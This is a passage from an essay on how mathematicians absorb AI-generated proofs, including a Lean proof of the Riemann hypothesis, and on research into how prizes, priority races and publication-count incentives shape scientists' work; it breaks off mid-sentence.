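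Many people run similar models on the same famous problems, so several sometimes solve the same one. This happened with the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns a string of random bits sent through a channel that flips each bit with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that no one-bit summary of the original string gives more information about the noisy string than a single original bit does. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) lists three independent proofs in addition to a result in OpenAI's collection. One combines entropy with spectral arguments, another turns the problem into a differential equation, and a third extends the theorem to summaries of several bits. Most of this work is redundant if only the first proof counts, but it may still help mathematicians understand the theorem, since three different arguments show more about why it is true than one does.

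Not all duplication has that benefit. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) thought, on a first look, that the two papers used similar techniques. If so, mathematicians may learn only one new idea from reading two difficult papers.

People have begun to look for reusable tools in the October papers. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) identifies the main device in the Unique Games proof. It is a rule C that gives each point x of a space a label, such that shifting x by a label k also shifts its label by k: C(x + k) = C(x) + k. The proof pairs this rule with a kind of random noise that rarely changes the label, but that any sufficiently rich family of linear tests detects at least one time in eight. In 2018, three researchers proposed more complicated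 tests for the same purpose but could not make them fit together. The proof keeps the simple tests and changes the noise instead. The Lean version also formalises several important older theorems from scratch, which could save other people work.

Mathematicians had already developed some of the tools. Roman Sauer has a favourite trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, and he had recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. He found the same trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". A mathematician who already knows the trick, which is the difficult part, can learn from these solutions quickly, but someone outside the field would have to learn it first.

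### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Alpöge released no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the code is probably longer than all the Lean humans have written. Others began working on it at once.

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
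| 20 | Alpöge releases the note and 17 million lines of Lean |
| 21 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof, and Michael Rubinstein posts a 164-page guide to it |
| 22 | Rubinstein extends the guide to 265 pages |
| 25 | A version of the proof with 76,000 lines appears |

The shorter version has less than 0.5% as many lines and also passed Rubinstein's computer checks. At a line a second, reading it would take about 21 hours instead of 197 days. Most of the original length was unnecessary, and removing it took only five days. But the shorter version is still code, and a reader who follows every line may not learn which steps matter.

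Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, is trying to explain the steps in the language of his field. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a guide he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide deduces the hypothesis from two estimates and a main inequality, which limits the size of a certain weighted sum over powers of primes. It proves the estimates for suitably chosen primes, using published theorems. It does not prove the main inequality, but reduces it to thirteen further statements and works through the simplest case in full. The Lean proof establishes what the guide leaves open, so these gaps show how much remains to be explained but cast no doubt on the theorem.

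McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard on what mathematicians have learned: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao had suggested in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody had connected. Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anybody can yet tell. If he is right, mathematicians overestimated how much new theory the problem required, which is worth knowing but is less than many had hoped for.

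The missing explanation matters more for the Riemann hypothesis than for most theorems. Mathematicians often assume the hypothesis in their work, so proving it also proves many other results. But Aaronson writes that OpenAI's October result on the zeros, which a later AI result strengthened, already had most of those consequences for number theory. Much of what the full proof could still contribute is therefore insight, which nobody can yet get from it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

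De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that the Lean code isn't a proof, because a proof must be something people can share and understand. This is partly a dispute about a word, since the code establishes that the hypothesis is true, which nobody knew before November, whatever one calls it. They are right that most of the insight is still missing, but it seems premature to call the result "empty" when people had been studying it for only days. Interest is high, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne's talk on the proof packed a Cambridge lecture theatre.

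### Cohn's argument about debt

Programmers speak of technical debt when quick, messy code leaves extra work for whoever has to maintain it. Henry Cohn of MIT applied the idea to mathematics three weeks before the October release, arguing in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that unexplained solutions leave the mathematical community with work to do later.

The argument starts from the claim that mathematical facts are of little use to people who don't understand them. Someone without that understanding will usually ask the wrong question, and a bare answer to it won't help much. Like Tao, Cohn thinks readers have to rebuild the ideas for themselves, so even a clearly written solution is only a small part of the job. He considers an impenetrable solution barely progress.

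Cohn also describes an informal bargain behind lists of open problems. A mathematician who publishes a good problem shows others what is worth trying, and whoever solves it is expected to help everyone understand the solution and, where possible, pose new problems. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska then solved, winning a Fields Medal for the work. He thinks he gained too, because her solution opened new lines of work that he could join. An AI company that takes a problem from the list and leaves a cryptic proof benefits from the list without providing the explanation and new problems expected in return.

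AI companies benefit from a proof as soon as they announce it. Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that the industry sees mathematics as a way to persuade investors that it is approaching superintelligence, and an announcement is enough for that. The people who then make the proof readable still get little credit, though Cohn expects this to change, perhaps quickly.

The comparison with debt has limits. Nobody has to digest a theorem that nobody wants to use, so some of the postponed work may never need doing. Formal checking also does part of the work in advance, so anybody can rely on a properly checked Lean theorem while waiting for an explanation. By contrast, Cohn's own example of a solution that failed to spread is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, which other mathematicians have been unable to understand fully and don't know whether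 to believe. AI can also help with the explaining, as it did for Moshkovitz and Rubinstein.

AI can't read on someone's behalf. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) answers the objection that AI will make each mathematician so effective that fewer will be needed by arguing that deep understanding takes time however good the tools are. He imagines research groups that each spend a term or a year on one set of AI ideas. If every problem needed a group for a year, the October release alone would occupy 372 groups, though many of the results surely need less time.

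### Proofs that people have already reworked

Mathematicians have absorbed other AI proofs within weeks. The best-documented example concerns the Komlós conjecture, which is about any number of vectors, each of length at most 1, in a space of any dimension. The conjecture is that you can reverse the direction of some of them so that every coordinate of their sum stays between −K and K, where K is the same constant however many vectors there are.

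*Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) follows what happened after the first proof, which involved an AI research agent called Odin. That proof was technical and gave a constant K of about 7.5. Akbas and Sra, also using AI, lowered this to about 6.9. Bandeira then found that much of the heavy machinery was unnecessary for anyone who didn't need the best constant, and wrote up a simpler version. Karingula and Lovett found a proof with even less machinery. A third approach gives an algorithm, and Bansal explained how it differs from earlier attempts. The sequence closely matches Tao's stages after verification. The choice of goal also affected the proofs, since researchers pursuing a smaller K kept the machinery, while those who wanted a clear argument could drop it.

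In other cases, specialists did this work before publishing. Khanna, Putterman and Song's November paper gives a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. The best earlier method without randomness was slower than linear time by a factor that grows almost imperceptibly, and no one had closed that gap for decades. The three researchers write that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

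Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did something similar in October with a proof from an internal Anthropic model, which they both simplified and strengthened. One of the problems they treat, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that no algorithm for it could have a running time with an exponent below 2, and had used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard. The new exponent is 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that lowers n² by only about 1%, so it has no practical use. The result matters because it removes an assumption, so a clear explanation of why that assumption failed is especially valuable.

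OpenAI's October release included an algorithm that multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^(9/4) operations, where the previous record was about n^2.37. Doubling n now multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. Aaronson described the approach as completely different from the one behind earlier records. Outside researchers had re-proved the method by late November, according to a report by Maier that month.

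### Competition for attention

People may not have time even for results they could understand. On November 20, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. Williams writes that it would have been huge news on any other day. Five days later, Aaronson discussed Yupan Liu's AI-assisted paper on quantum interactive proofs, which he thought would have been one of the top results of 2025. Although it had appeared only days earlier, he had almost forgotten it. This is only one person's account, but Aaronson follows the field for a living and writes about it for a wide audience. If he nearly forgot such a result, many of his readers probably never noticed it.

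### Which results people absorbed, and how quickly

| Result | Who has worked on it | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanning trees | Khanna, Putterman and Song | simplified before publication |
| 3SUM | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | simplified and strengthened before publication |
| Komlós conjecture | at least five groups or authors | three main lines of proof by November |
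| Matrix multiplication | outside researchers | re-proved within seven weeks |
| Unique Games | Moshkovitz and *What the Machine Invented* | central device isolated within a month |
| Riemann hypothesis | Rubinstein and others | shortened within five days, still mostly unexplained |

These results attracted enough interest to leave a record, so they can't show what happened to the rest of the 372 problems. Specialists may also have chosen proofs that looked easy to simplify. They all worked on questions that they or their colleagues already knew well, and they mostly improved one proof at a time.

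They also earned ordinary credit for a theorem by explaining the mathematics well. Khanna, Putterman and Song signed the paper on spanning trees, and Karingula and Lovett have a proof of the Komlós conjecture to their names, though they weren't first. OpenAI's October manuscripts, by contrast, name no authors, so no mathematician's reputation depends on whether readers can follow them. Wilton objects that the company doesn't submit them to journals either.

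## How prizes and priority races have changed scientists' work

Mathematicians and scientists competed for prizes and priority long before AI companies joined them. Economists and other researchers have measured how this competition changes research. Their studies don't involve AI, but unlike the AI cases, they include a comparison group of people or topics that faced different rewards.

### Fields medallists after the award

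The Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, goes to two to four mathematicians under 40 every four years. Its founder, John Charles Fields, wanted it to recognise past work and to be "an encouragement for further achievement". In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) tested whether winning it encourages mathematicians to achieve more.

To estimate what Fields medallists would have done without the medal, Borjas and Doran looked for mathematicians who could easily have won it. Luck plays a large part in who wins. Oded Schramm, for example, was about three weeks too old for the 2002 medal. Borjas and Doran started with the winners of six other major prizes and kept the 43 whose work from the years when they were eligible for the medal had the most citations per year. They compared these contenders with 47 medallists, using the American Mathematical Society's database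 of papers, which sorts mathematics into 73 fields.

Before the age of 40, the medallists and the contenders both published about 3.4 papers a year. After the award, the medallists' output dropped by about 1.4 papers a year relative to the contenders', allowing for age, calendar year and differences between individuals. Another version of the calculation gave a drop of 24%. The medallists' papers also had fewer citations each, and they seem to have taken on slightly fewer doctoral students.

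The medallists also changed subjects. Borjas and Doran defined each mathematician's familiar fields as the two they had published in most before the medal year, plus closely related fields, up to 30 in all. Before that year, about 5% of each group's papers fell outside these fields. Afterwards the share rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists. A paper in an unfamiliar field took about 0.2 years longer to prepare. The medal led to roughly 0.6 extra papers of this kind a year, which would take about 12% of a medallist's time. By this rough calculation, exploring new fields explains half of the fall in output.

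Some of the exploration was very valuable. Stephen Smale, who had won the Fields Medal for work in topology, went on to build mathematical foundations for chaos theory, and David Mumford moved into the mathematics of vision. Publishing fewer papers didn't necessarily mean contributing less. The number of papers is itself a proxy for contribution, and Thurston's decision to circulate notes and hold back proofs would have appeared as a fall in output.

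The medallists' later choices suggest that, earlier in their careers, they had stayed in fields where they could produce theorems quickly. Winning the medal changed mathematicians' work more than the end of the competition for it did. Contenders who became too old to win produced about as much as before and ventured into new fields only a little more. This is probably because a contender's reputation still depends on the next theorem, while a medallist's no longer does. If so, the ordinary rewards for proving theorems may narrow mathematicians' work more than the medal does.

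The sample of contenders may be skewed toward people who stayed unusually productive, because two of the six prizes used to find them, the Abel and the Wolf, usually come late in a career. But Borjas and Doran got similar results when they left out everyone who had won either prize. More fundamentally, the study can't show how mathematicians would work if the medal did not exist, because everyone in it had a chance of winning.

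### Whether prizes draw researchers to a topic

A prize may also change what other people work on. They could take it as a sign that the topic is promising, or that the best work on it is already done. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 prizes from many disciplines, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each award to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 prized topics, or about four per award.

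The study compared each prized topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown in the same way in each of the ten years before the prize. Growth was matched on six measures, including papers, citations and the number of newcomers. The prized topics began to outgrow the others the year after the award. Ten years later they had 40% more papers a year than the matched topics, 37% more newcomers and 47% more of their discipline's most cited scientists. More of the people already working on the prized topics also stayed.

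Prized topics grew fastest when the prize was for recent work or specific to one discipline, while prize money made less difference. Extra funding does not obviously explain the growth, because grant support stayed about the same after the prize among 2,853 prized topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

Prizes did draw researchers to the prized topics, but this did not necessarily harm other research. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time and had to choose some topic anyway. The others came from other topics, and the study doesn't measure what those topics lost. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which contenders who missed a prize were later cited less than expected, which suggests that prizes partly move attention from one group to another. Papers on prized topics averaged about 8% more citations than papers on the matched topics,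 so the newcomers did not obviously lower the standard, although a prize can attract citations regardless of quality.

The growth may reflect useful signalling, if prize committees recognise promising topics and other researchers follow their judgement. But committees may also choose topics that are about to grow anyway, and Jin and colleagues don't claim that the prizes caused the growth. Only 60% of the prized topics outgrew their own matched group, so a prize is a weak predictor of any one topic's growth. The results are at least as consistent with useful signalling as with harmful diversion, but they can't distinguish between the two.

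These prizes also differ from rewards for solving a named problem, such as the Millennium Prizes or Erdős's bounties. A committee that honours past work can wait to see which ideas other people found useful, and its choice leaves the topic open to everyone. A bounty names its target in advance, and once the problem is solved there may be less left to attract newcomers. The growth of topics after scientific prizes is therefore weak evidence that bounties have the same effect.

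### Racing to solve protein structures

Counts of papers and researchers don't measure the quality of the work. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of large molecules such as proteins, is unusual in having objective measures of the quality of its results. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. To find the shape, scientists usually grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them, and build a model of the atoms that fits the pattern of scattered X-rays.

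Journals require scientists to deposit their models in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive's software scores each model on three things:

- how fine the detail in the X-ray data is
- how well the model fits data that the scientists set aside for testing
- how many implausible bond angles the model contains

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) combined the three scores into one index to study how competition affects quality.

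They began with a mathematical model of two scientists who may both pursue the same project. Each first decides how much to invest in getting started, and a bigger investment makes success more likely. A scientist who gets started then decides how long to work before publishing, without knowing whether a rival is close behind. The scientist chooses the working time m that maximises

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]

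The first factor discounts later rewards. P is the project's potential, or the value of a perfect result, and Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises with time but ever more slowly. π is the chance of finishing first, and a and b are the shares of credit for coming first and second. Extra work raises Q but lowers π if there may be a rival.

In the model, a project's importance multiplies everything else in the scientist's expected reward, so it has no direct effect on how long the scientist should spend on the project. A scientist without rivals would take as much care over an important protein as over a minor one. But important projects justify a bigger initial investment, so a rival is more likely to be working on them too, which gives each scientist a reason to finish sooner. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their lowest-quality work on the most important projects.

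Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 structures that were the first of their kind in the archive. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting its citations from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

In university and company labs, the high-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. The labs finished these proteins' structures about two and a half months sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, that drop would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

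Some of the quality gap may arise because important proteins are harder to solve. Larger proteins do tend to have worse scores, but allowing for size reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared the ordinary labs with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that solve a wide variety of structures for other scientists to use. These groups have less reason to race because they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, while the other labs do so for more than four fifths. The figures below follow from Hill and Stein's regression results.

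| Change from a low-potential to a high-potential protein | University and company labs | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |
| Quality index, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

The two kinds of team did about equally good work on the least promising proteins. Quality declined in both as the proteins became more important, but it declined less in the genomics groups. Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition is the difference between the two declines, about 0.4 standard deviations. The smaller decline in the genomics groups may mean that important proteins are somewhat harder, or that these groups also race a little. The comparison is not as good as a randomised experiment, because the genomics groups tended to study smaller and less popular proteins. But if important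 proteins are generally harder, that would affect both groups and not explain the difference between them.

A survey experiment supports the same explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and randomly told some that a rival was probably working on it and others that nobody else was. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, which lowered an index of care by 3.4%. Scientists in nine other fields, none of them mathematics, mostly gave similar answers.

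The loss of quality can hinder drug design. A rough model may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein usually requires more detail. About 35% of the structures from ordinary labs fell short of one proposed standard for drug design. Other scientists later solved many of the structures again, which recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but on average the best version came out four years after the first.

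Solving a structure again usually means growing new crystals and starting almost from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 a structure. The lower figure is more informative, because the higher one includes every repeated structure, even those that brought no improvement. Even the lower figure may be too high, because scientists would probably have repeated some structures anyway as equipment improved.

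Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding such races. A team that had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and other teams usually left that protein alone. The first team could then take its time over the remaining work, where patience improves the result. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

### What it costs to come second

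How much scientists rush depends on how much they lose by coming second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured that loss using 1,611 races from the same archive. In each race, at least two teams had independently deposited the same structure before any of their versions became public. The losing team had therefore finished its work and would have been first without the rival.

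The losing papers had 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so the races were far from winner-takes-all. Losing did more harm to beginners, whose later work had 34% fewer citations, compared with 16% fewer for experienced scientists.

Reputation also affected how the citations were split. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one got 65% of them, but an obscure lab that won got only 46%, less than the well-known lab it had beaten.

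Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen in such races.

| | Scientists' estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first while a paper is under review | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that the losing paper still gets published | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

Scientists therefore greatly overestimated both the risk of coming second and the credit they would lose, and these beliefs could be enough to make them rush. Suppose that a paper has reached 80% of its potential quality and another month would raise this to 84%. If credit is proportional to quality and coming second reduces it by 21%, waiting is worthwhile unless the chance of losing the race that month is above about 23%. A scientist who believes that the reduction is 59% would publish at once if the chance were above about 8%. Accurate information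 might reduce rushing even if the rewards stayed the same.

Researchers who come second may lose more in pure mathematics than in experimental science. Hill and Stein point out that a second experimental result has some value as a check on the first. A correct proof doesn't need that kind of confirmation. But a second proof can still be valuable if it uses different ideas, as the later proofs of the Komlós conjecture did.

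Some of the biologists who lost added something new in a similar way. These teams had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost after depositing, and they tended to solve additional structures and write more about what the protein does. Losing early seems to have led them to put more effort into explaining the result.

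### How far the protein findings apply to mathematics

In Hill and Stein's model, races lower quality when three conditions hold. Researchers must agree in advance on which projects are promising, they must lose a lot by coming second, and extra time must steadily improve the work. Famous open problems meet the first condition very well, because researchers already know which ones they are. They probably meet the second too.

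The third holds only for part of a mathematician's work. Finding a proof can depend on a sudden idea, so an extra month may not help. But once the proof exists, more time usually improves the explanation. Races in mathematics should therefore harm explanation more than correctness, especially when Lean checks the proof. This happened with Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers on the Euler equations.

Poor work is also easier to repair in mathematics than in biology, because a mathematician can edit a badly written proof but a biologist can't edit a poor crystal. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, soon became far shorter. Mathematics therefore has no close equivalent to the multibillion-dollar cost of repeating protein structures. The main loss is the time of people who could have been doing something else.

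Nobody can repeat the protein study in mathematics at present. Hill and Stein chose structural biology because its scores measure how well scientists did the work separately from how important the question was, and they find it hard to imagine a similarly objective ranking for mathematics papers. Without one, nobody can tell how much quality mathematics has lost to races, even in the decades before AI.

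### CASP and AlphaFold

A contest can attract publicity and still reward useful work. One example is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994. Entrants try to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, without determining the shape by experiment.

According to CASP (2026), the organisers look for structures that experimenters are about to solve, then release only the sequences. Entrants submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. More than 100 research centres took part in 2026 and submitted tens of thousands of models.

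Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold came first in CASP in 2018, and a redesigned version won by a wide margin in 2020. According to the organisers' summary, entrants first predicted most proteins' overall folds correctly in 2018. By 2020 many predictions were about as accurate as experiments, and in 2022 predictions for groups of proteins that bind together improved greatly.

These results made headlines, but they also gave biologists a tool for studying proteins that nobody had crystallised. Prediction has spread further since. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas, produced with ESMFold2, that greatly enlarges the known range of proteins.

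Several features of CASP encouraged teams to win by building useful methods. The experimental answers were not public, so teams could not adjust their methods to fit them. The organisers chose the proteins, so teams could not announce only the cases that had gone well. Each contest used new proteins, so a winning method had to work on unfamiliar ones, as it would in a biologist's lab. The score measured how close a prediction came to the real structure, which is what biologists want to know. All teams worked to the same timetable, so they gained nothing by finishing before their rivals.

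The contest also has several categories. Its organisers reported that results in some important areas seemed to have plateaued in 2024, and they made breakthroughs their main goal for 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories that year. Its system runs several prediction engines and selects the best candidate structure. A system like this could win without a fundamentally new idea, but its predictions would still be useful if they were more accurate.

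It is hard to know how much of the progress CASP caused, because there is no similar field without a contest to compare it with. AlphaFold also learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank, which experimenters had spent decades producing. The genomics groups contributed many of those structures, including some that never appeared in a journal article. An accurate prediction also doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does. A biologist designing a drug can often manage without that explanation, whereas mathematicians often want a proof mainly for what it explains.

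Mathematics can copy some of CASP's features, as the FrontierMath Erdős test does with its fixed list of problems. Open problems have no hidden answers to compare submissions with, but a proof checker such as Lean can verify proofs instead. A score that measures nearly everything users want is much harder to copy, because Lean can't measure understanding. CASP also rewards methods that work on one new protein after another, whereas an open problem needs to be solved only once, and its solution may not help with the next.

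## Rewarding researchers for counts of papers and citations

Most scientists' jobs, pay and funding depend more on how many papers they publish, where they publish them and how often others cite them than on winning major prizes or beating rivals to famous results. Since the 1980s, governments and universities have tied money to these counts. A count of papers is a cruder measure than a list of solved problems, but countries introduced these incentives at different times, so researchers can compare what happened with and without them.

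### Cash for papers

*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) used the records of the journal *Science*, which include rejected papers. Between 2000 and 2009 the journal received 110,870 research papers and accepted 7.3% of them. Eleven of the 30 countries in the study introduced a national incentive to publish during those years. The percentages below come from a regression that compared each country's submissions before and after the change, allowing for its spending on university research and for worldwide trends.

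| Incentive | Countries | Change in submissions | Change in papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus to the author | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2% (not significant) |
| Funding for the institution | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21% (not significant) |
| Promotion or salary | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% |

Cash bonuses had the largest effect on submissions and no detectable effect on publications. Scientists apparently sent *Science* more papers with little chance of acceptance, which its editors and reviewers had to handle. Linking publications to careers led to a smaller increase in submissions but more published papers. We can't tell from one journal's data whether this was because research improved or because German and Spanish scientists sent *Science* good papers that would otherwise have gone to another leading journal.

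The finding about cash bonuses is also uncertain. It rests on three countries, and Turkey's bonuses began only in 2008. The margin of error for publications runs from a fall of about 46% to a rise of about 78%, so a substantial benefit remains possible. Franzoni and colleagues say that they can't test for causality, and that other reforms may have begun at the same time as the incentives.

China's bonuses were by far the biggest. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) covers 168 bonus policies that 100 Chinese universities had issued since 1999. The payment for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000. By 2016, a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned its first author an average of $43,783, when professors' salaries averaged around $8,600 a year. Less prestigious universities paid more than elite ones, despite having much smaller budgets.

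One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single journal of crystal structures and collected more than half of all the bonuses the university paid between 2004 and 2009. According to the account that Quan and colleagues cite, he spent those years finding new structures in his laboratory and reporting them to that journal, because longer projects would have earned him less. This is the effort diversion that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. The structures were presumably real, and the papers were what the university had asked for. But one extreme case can't show how a typical professor responded.

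China's output in international journals rose about seventeenfold between 1995 and 2013, which Quan and colleagues count as a success for the bonuses. But spending on research and development rose more than thirtyfold over the same period and could explain much of the growth. They did not test whether universities with bigger bonuses published more. They also warn of fraud, noting that corrections to papers by Chinese authors rose from 2 in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016. Corrections are a poor measure of fraud, since honest authors issue them too.

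Universities' early policies often paid the same for every paper in the Web of Science, a large citation index, but later ones paid according to the journal's rank. Zhejiang University paid $525 in 2002 for a paper in any of several modest library science journals, and by 2015 it paid nothing for papers in most of those journals. This change reduced the reward for publishing many papers, but it tied payments to a journal's average citations, which are a poor measure of any particular paper. In 2020 the Chinese government told institutions to stop paying cash for papers.

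### Australia's formula and the dispute about it

Australia paid universities instead of authors. From 1995, part of each university's research funding depended on a formula that included the number of publications, regardless of quality. Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, calculates that a journal article earned a university 761 Australian dollars in 1996 and 3,307 in 2002.

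Butler sorted journals into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles, then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group. The later period in the table begins just before the universities started reporting their publications to the government.

| Journals | All sciences, early 1980s to about 1990 | All sciences, about 1991 to 1998 | Mathematics, about 1991 to 1998 |
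|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% | +1% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% | +43% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% | +34% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% | +77% |

The formula did not apply to Australia's hospitals, government agencies or national research organisation, and their output shows no similar turning point. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. Together, these comparisons are good evidence that the formula increased output. Universities had to prove that their papers had passed peer review, and Butler doesn't accuse them of faking anything. The extra papers were mostly ordinary papers in less-cited journals.

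The more famous claim, that quality fell, is disputed. Butler noted in an earlier article, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, that Australia had dropped from sixth to tenth of 11 countries in citation impact. But that drop took place between 1988 and 1993, before publication counts entered the formula, so the formula can't have caused it. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and concluded that Australian research improved after the reforms and that any effect of this kind of funding on quality was positive. The same journal published a separate comment on the disagreement, Martin's *When social scientists disagree* (2017).

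Butler's table supports part of the criticism. If academics had neglected their best work to turn out weaker papers, the universities' share of papers in the most cited journals should have fallen, but it rose by 28%. Mathematics comes closest to being an exception, but even its share in the most cited journals hardly changed, while its share in the least cited ones rose by 77%. Mathematicians might still have written more excellent papers without the formula, but the table can't show that.

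In 1999 the government proposed dropping publication counts because they seemed to encourage volume at the expense of quality, but it gave way when the universities' association objected. More than half of the universities, particularly smaller ones, were getting a larger share of their funding from publications than the formula's nominal 10%. Central Queensland University, however, complained that collecting and checking the data cost more than the publications earned.

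### Weighted counts

Norway designed its formula with Australia's experience in mind. According to Schneider's *Publications or Citations*, the formula gives extra points for leading journals and publishers, which together produce about a fifth of each field's publications, and divides the points for a paper among its authors' institutions. Norwegian output rose considerably, but citations rose only a little. The government mainly wanted more international publishing, and the formula largely achieved that.

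Denmark adopted a version of the Norwegian system in 2009. An article earned 1 point in an ordinary journal and 3 in a leading one. *Quantitative quality* (Deutz, Drachen and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers in the natural sciences and technology then published more in the higher-ranked journals, while the health sciences hardly changed. Social scientists wrote more journal articles, and scholars in the humanities wrote more chapters for edited books. The points were meant to divide money among universities, but some heads of department told individual researchers to earn at least two points a year. The study has no comparison group, so other pressures to publish in prestigious journals may explain part of the shift.

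It is harder to find out whether such rules change what people study than whether they change where people publish. Neff draws on 30 long interviews with ecologists in Mexico to argue, in *Publication incentives undermine the utility of science*, that incentives to publish have made research less useful to the country. Interviews can reveal changes of subject that counts would miss, but they depend on people's memories of what they would have done otherwise. Vassallo studied the UK's 2014 research assessment by comparing British universities with a weighted combination of similar universities that the assessment did not affect. The study found no evidence of the shift from economics to business topics that some economists had feared, and no significant rise in output per author.

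### Self-citation in Italy

A 2010 law required Italian academics to pass a national qualification before becoming professors. In the sciences, candidates had to beat the median of existing professors on at least two of three measures, based on their articles, their citations and a combination of the two. Self-citations counted, so researchers could improve two of the three measures by adding a few references to their own work in each new paper.

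Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, followed more than 15,000 Italian professors through the change. Self-citation rates rose by an average of 9.5%, after allowing for how many papers each professor had available to cite, how many co-authors they had and how specialised they were. Rates rose in all disciplines. The size of the rise depended on how much a professor stood to gain from the qualification, which is the best evidence that the rules caused it.

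A 9.5% rise would turn a self-citation rate of 20% into about 22%, so most professors changed their habits only slightly. Some of the extra citations may have been reasonable, because people who build on their own work should cite it. Some other change in publishing habits could also account for part of the increase, because there were no professors under the old rules to compare with. Still, the increase looks more like gaming than anything in the Australian data, since an unnecessary reference adds nothing to a paper.

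### Why mathematics left the highly cited list

Citation counts are particularly easy to game in mathematics. Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science, publishes a yearly list of highly cited researchers that the Shanghai ranking of universities uses. To get on the list, a researcher needs several papers among the 1% most cited for their field and year. Mathematicians publish slowly, cite few papers and work in small specialties, so a recent paper may need only a modest number of citations to reach the top 1%. A few people can supply those citations by agreeing to cite one another.

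In 2023 Clarivate left mathematics off its list of highly cited researchers, having first tried removing suspicious individuals. It explained that small increases in publication and citation distort the picture of the whole field, which makes mathematics more vulnerable to manipulation. This is close to the original form of Goodhart's law, since the pressure to raise citation counts destroyed their value as a signal.

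The International Mathematical Union and the International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, known as ICIAM, set up a joint working group on the problem. Its report, *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (Agricola, Heller and colleagues, 2025), describes several businesses that sell better numbers:

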